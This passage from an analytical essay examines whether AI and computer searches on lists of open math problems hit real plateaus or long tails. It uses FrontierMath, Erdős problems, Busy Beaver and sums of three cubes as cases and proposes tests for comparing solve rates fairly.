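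One can also fit a distribution to the number of successes on each problem and use it to predict the results of more attempts. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on artificial data, their error in $b$ was about a tenth of what they got by extending the curve for the whole list. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a fit of this kind can give too much weight to the hardest problems. A more basic limitation is that the usual distributions have no separate group of problems at $p = 0$, so anyone who fits one is assuming from the start that there is no plateau.

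Open problems need not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmarks often do because their designers deliberately include a spread of difficulties, and because researchers are more interested in results that show a neat pattern.

### Test 4: Does the next model solve any of the remaining problems?

Even a real plateau applies only to the solver that reached it. FrontierMath's Tier 4 has 48 research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of them in two runs, and that all models combined had solved nine by then, or 19%. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra later scored 98%.

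OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, which could have helped Astra. But a score of 98% means Astra failed only one problem, so it solved at least 19 of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI. Epoch AI had also been correcting the benchmark in the meantime. Even if a third of the problems had been faulty, though, repairs could account for only 16 of the 38 additional problems solved as the total rose from nine to 47.

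If a new model solves many of the remaining problems, the plateau was a limit of the old model. If it solves none, the problems may be impossible, may need something both models lack, or may only need a larger budget. A few new solutions are harder to interpret, because the old model might also have solved a few on another try. The old model should therefore get the same extra attempts as the new one.

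The remaining set is also biased against the old model because it consists of that model's failures. Suppose two models can each solve 50 of 100 problems, and whether one can solve a problem is unrelated to whether the other can. The second model will solve about 25 of the 50 that the first one failed, although it is no better. Showing that a new model is better requires running both on the whole list. This bias was probably small on the 290 easier FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI sorted its runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 solved problems were each solved by at least two groups, which suggests that the models had similar strengths.

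### Test 5: How does the solver do on a fresh sample?

The first four tests apply to a single list of problems. Testing whether a whole field is running out of accessible problems requires new ones chosen in the same way from the same source. If the solver does as well on these as it first did on the old list, the solve rate fell because the easier problems on that list were solved first. If it does worse, and the new problems are comparable to the old ones, that is evidence of depletion.

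The Busy Beaver campaigns come close to this test, since tools built to settle the last five-state machines also settled many on the six-state list.

Bloom's list gained 176 open Erdős problems between September 2025 and October 2026, and these could serve as a fresh sample. But they come from more scattered sources than the earlier problems, so mathematicians may have neglected them more, which would make them easier on average. The sample is also too small to give a good chance of detecting a fall in the solve rate from 6% to 3%, which would take about 750 problems in each sample.

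### Sums of three cubes: a long tail in number theory

Some problems have a long tail that mathematicians can predict. Take the question of which whole numbers $n$ are the sum of three cubes, where the numbers cubed may be negative:

$$x^3 + y^3 + z^3 = n.$$

It is easy to write 29 as a sum of three cubes, since 27 + 1 + 1 = 29, but 32 has no solution. A cube always leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, so three cubes can't add up to a number that leaves 4 or 5. This rule excludes 222 of the positive whole numbers below 1,000. Anyone who didn't know it would see the search level off at 777 solved numbers, a plateau that test 1 would explain.

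The mathematician Roger Heath-Brown conjectured in 1992 that every other number has infinitely many solutions. The reason to expect this is a counting argument. Consider all triples whose largest number, ignoring signs, lies between $B$ and $10B$. How many there are is proportional to $B^3$, but their cubes add up to values spread over a range that is also proportional to $B^3$. The expected number of triples that hit $n$ exactly is therefore about the same whatever $B$ is. Each tenfold extension of the search brings as many expected solutions as the last, and the total up to $B$ is

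$$\rho_n \ln B,$$

where the constant $\rho_n$ depends on the remainders that $n$ leaves on division by various primes.

In *On a question of Mordell*, Booker and Sutherland (2020) compared this prediction with the known solutions for numbers up to 1,000. The count never differed from the predicted line by more than 42 over 6,256 data points, although they had fitted the line's height to the data.

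The computing needed grows much faster than the expected number of solutions. Since $x^3+y^3 = n - z^3$ and $x^3+y^3$ is a multiple of $x+y$, the sum $x+y$ must divide $n - z^3$. A computer can go through the possible values of $x+y$ and test only the few values of $z$ that fit each one. The work is then nearly proportional to the search range $B$, so each tenfold increase in the range takes about ten times as much computing as the one before, for the same expected number of new solutions.

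In 1964, according to Bernstein, 70 numbers below 1,000 still had no known solution as a sum of three cubes. *New sums of three cubes* (Elsenhans and Jahnel, 2009) and later searches reduced that number.

| Date | Extent of the search | Numbers below 1,000 still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Early computer search | 70 |
| 2009 | All three numbers up to 10¹⁴ | 14 |
| 2016 | All three numbers up to 10¹⁵ | 13 |
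| Early 2019 | Smallest of the three up to 10¹⁶ | 11 |
| September 2019 | Smallest of the three up to 10¹⁷ | 8 |
| January 2021 | Part of the range up to 10¹⁹ | 7 |

(The sizes ignore signs.)

The best-known case was 33, which had been open for 64 years. Booker (2019), in *Cracking the problem with 33*, found

$$8{,}866{,}128{,}975{,}287{,}528^3 - 8{,}778{,}405{,}442{,}862{,}239^3 - 2{,}736{,}111{,}468{,}807{,}040^3 = 33.$$

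The largest of these numbers is only about nine times the limit of the 2016 search, and nothing about that search suggested that a solution was so close. Later in 2019 Booker and Sutherland solved 42, the last open number below 100, on a network of about 500,000 home computers:

$$12{,}602{,}123{,}297{,}335{,}631^3 + 80{,}435{,}758{,}145{,}817{,}515^3 - 80{,}538{,}738{,}812{,}075{,}974^3 = 42.$$

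The seven numbers still open are 114, 390, 627, 633, 732, 921 and 975. The sorting effect shows in their constants. Extending the range tenfold adds about 1.3 expected solutions for an average number below 1,000 (leaving out multiples of 8, 27 and other cubes), but only 0.08 to 0.30 for each of these seven. Luck matters too, since the formula predicts 4.5 solutions for 627 with all three numbers up to 10¹⁵, and there are none.

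The seven constants together imply about one new solution for each further tenfold extension of the search. This is a clear example of a long tail, and a better method doesn't change its shape. Booker and Sutherland's improvements made the search for 33 about 25 times faster, but for 114, searching a range 25 times as large adds only 0.19 expected solutions.

Epoch AI's *Finding three integer cubes that sum to 114* (2026) calculates that the search range would have to grow 27-million-fold to add one expected solution. Under a simple random model, the searches so far had about an 8% chance of finding nothing even if solutions are as common as Heath-Brown's conjecture implies. But 114 gets attention because it is one of the numbers for which the searches failed, so that low chance is no reason to think it has no solution.

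*Sum of Three Cubes*, on Epoch AI's list of open problems for AI, asks solvers to write 114 as a sum of three cubes and to find a new way of writing 3. An AI that only ran the existing search would face the same long tail. Escaping it would require an idea that makes the work grow more slowly than the search range.

### The cases compared

| Case | Total known? | Solve rate | Response to more budget | Response to a new model or method | Verdict |
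|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state Busy Beaver | Yes, 181,385,789 machines | 100% | Returns fell steeply within each method | One new method settled 96% of what was left | Several plateaus, each ended by a new method |
| Six-state Busy Beaver | Yes, about 33 billion | All but 1,303 | Heavier settings solved 11 of 2,728 | A new method solved 113 of 1,534 | Long tail, perhaps ending in a plateau |
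| Implications between laws | Yes, 22,028,942 | 100% | Exhaustive search became impractical at five elements | New constructions settled the rest | Long tail, now finished |
| Erdős problems, Aletheia | Yes, 700 | 0.6% new solutions | Not measured | Later systems solved famous problems | No lasting plateau |
| Integer-sequence conjectures | Yes, 492 | 9% for AlphaProof Nexus | Not measured | Another model solved at least 100 of the 448 left | Limit of one solver |
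| Bloom's hard Erdős problems | Yes, 68 | 3% for Astra | Just under one solution per doubling | People and AI solved 12 of the 63 that Astra left | Unclear for Astra, no plateau overall |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 5.9% full solutions | Not published | No comparison yet | Unknown |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Yes, 290 | 29% for GPT-5 | 46% after 32 runs, with shrinking gains | All models together reached 57% | Apparent plateau, perhaps due to faulty problems |
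| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Yes, 48 | 13% for GPT-5 Pro | 17% after two runs | Astra scored 98% | Any plateau has ended |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes, 500 | 80.9% | Not measured at that score | Six points in six months | Partly a false ceiling |
| Sums of three cubes | Yes, 777 numbers | 99.1% | About one solution per tenfold search | A 25-fold speedup only extends the range | Long tail |
| Computer chips | No list | No solve rate; 35% growth a year | 18 times the researchers kept growth steady | Not separable from ordinary progress | Depletion without a plateau |
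| AI software | No list | No solve rate; roughly threefold a year | Research effort poorly known | AI now does some of the research | Unknown |

The largest gap in the evidence is how solve rates change with a larger budget. Aletheia went through the Erdős list only once, and OpenAI has not published results from repeated attempts at its 4,000 problems. Without repeated attempts, a 6% solve rate is consistent with either a plateau or a long tail. Almost nobody has run the control in test 4, which gives the old model as many new attempts as its successor.

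Putting the solve rates in order of date doesn't reliably fill the gaps, because the trend depends on the starting point. Aletheia found new solutions to 0.6% of its problems in December 2025. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 2.5% of its statements in May, Astra 3% of Bloom's problems by September, and OpenAI's next model fully solved 5.9% of its list in October. Those results suggest a tenfold rise in ten months. But Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the integer-sequence conjectures in August, and starting there gives a fivefold fall by October.

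Neither trend is meaningful, because the list of problems, the model, the budget and the definition of success all changed from one figure to the next. Suppose an old model solves 20% of an easy list and 1% of a hard one, and a new model doubles both rates, to 40% and 2%. The solve rate would appear to fall from 20% to 2% if the old model were tested on the easy list and the new one on the hard list, and to rise from 1% to 40% if the lists were swapped.

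Comparing the two figures requires running both models on one list or one model on both lists. Testing OpenAI's October model on the 700 problems that Aletheia tried would no longer be fair, because its training data may include published solutions to many of them. It would be better to run the December version of Aletheia on a sample of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, because it finished training before those solutions existed. If the budget and graders were also the same, the difference between the two scores would measure the improvement from one system to the other.
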